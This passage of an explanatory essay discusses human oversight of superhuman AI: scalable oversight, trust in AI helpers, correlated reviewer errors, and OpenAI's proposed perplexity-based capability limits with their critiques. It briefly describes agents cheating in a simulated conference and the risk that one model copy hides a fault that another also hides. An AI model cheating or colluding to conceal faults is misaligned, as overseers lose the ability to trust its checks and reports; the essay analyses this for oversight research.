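If the barrier is real, an AI could produce more than people could read and find proofs they had missed, but each step would use ideas they could learn. A system that got past the barrier by forming new concepts from raw data would still have to test them against the physical world, and could do so only as fast as experiments allow. The barrier is only a hypothesis, and it might not hold for groups of AI systems. AlphaGo also made moves that astonished experts, although it found them within a game whose rules people had supplied.

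A system can also be hard to follow without using entirely new concepts. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by Neil Lawrence that people form broad abstractions because they communicate slowly and have to compress what they know. A machine that exchanges data much faster may have less need to compress, so its reasoning might contain too much detail for any short explanation to capture.

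### Can AI help people keep up?

Optimists answer that people will also have AI to help them. A system can explain a proof at any level, answer questions about a single step, translate an argument into Lean or search another system's code for mistakes. Professional Go players have learned a great deal by studying the programs that beat them. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at the task. One proposal, Christiano's iterated amplification, breaks a hard task into parts and uses weaker systems to help people judge each part.

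Bodkin and colleagues find progress on such methods in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading laboratory using them in production. They also know of no research on how to extend *human* oversight to the huge volumes of code and experiments that automated research produces.

The main objection is that people then have to trust the helper. If the helper shows that a particular line of code gives the wrong answer, a person can confirm the fault without trusting it. But if it reports that a million lines contain no faults, the person can't check that claim any more easily than the code.

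Adding reviewers reduces the risk of missing a fault only if they make different mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their errors are independent. But two copies of one model may miss the same 10%, and if one hides a fault, the other may hide it too.

The simulated conference gives some support to both sides. Several agents noticed the cheating, warned their peers, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. The experimenters think the agents could have stopped it if they had been able to penalise the cheaters or call in help. So AI systems can sometimes catch problems that an automatic check misses, but nobody had told these agents to look for them, and an overseer couldn't count on others doing the same.

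Even a perfectly honest AI can't make people learn much faster. A student takes years to reach the frontier of a science, even with good teachers and textbooks. If AI made a decade of progress in a year, groups of specialists could each study a part of it and understand a fair amount. If it made a century of progress overnight, no explanation could bring its overseers up to date by morning. They could check whatever came with a proof, but would have to take the rest on trust or leave it unused. How well people can keep up depends on the speed of takeoff as well as the quality of the explanations.

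### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They argue that even if an AI shared human aims perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits would apply to the whole industry and could rise as safety techniques improve or as people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can monitor their models, and says monitoring has become harder as models have grown more capable.

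In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had raised the idea of a different kind of limit, a cap on how much the most capable systems could improve each year. That cap would give people time to catch up, while a ceiling set relative to people would apply however slowly a system approached it.

Any ceiling needs a measure of height. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed one eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens,

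log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score zero, so lower is better. Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on the company's own code. The percentages below are those scores converted into the typical probability given to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
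|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model that OpenAI tried on open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking" results |
| Expected in future | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Small changes in the score have accompanied large changes in ability. Pachocki thinks that research on training methods could see a jump like the one in mathematics as soon as 2027. He doubts that work on monitoring would advance fast enough for developers to use all of that progress safely. He wants them to agree not to go beyond a set score until they can understand and monitor AI well enough.

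He concedes that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, because companies train and test their models on different data. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and near that floor a tiny improvement might reflect a large gain in intelligence. The score also ignores what a model gains from reasoning at length before it answers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would barely have reflected the arrival of reasoning models.

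Other critics question how to interpret the scores. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of measurement, and quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Mowshowitz still considers the measure useful, and Cotra has welcomed its publication. Microsoft has scored one of its own models at 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, so companies can compare models when they cooperate. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders can't verify the scores without access to OpenAI's code.

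A more basic problem with using perplexity to set a limit "relative to people" is that no point on its scale corresponds to human ability. People are worse than even small language models at guessing the exact next token, so by this standard machines overtook them years ago. Perplexity can rank models against each other, but it can't measure how far a model's work is beyond what a person could follow or check.

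Perplexity would also be a poor warning sign for an AI that improved itself in isolation. A system that rewrote its tools and instructions overnight, without retraining its network, could become more capable while its perplexity stayed the same.

The proposal also lacks most of the details a rule needs. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman's later post leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments might play.
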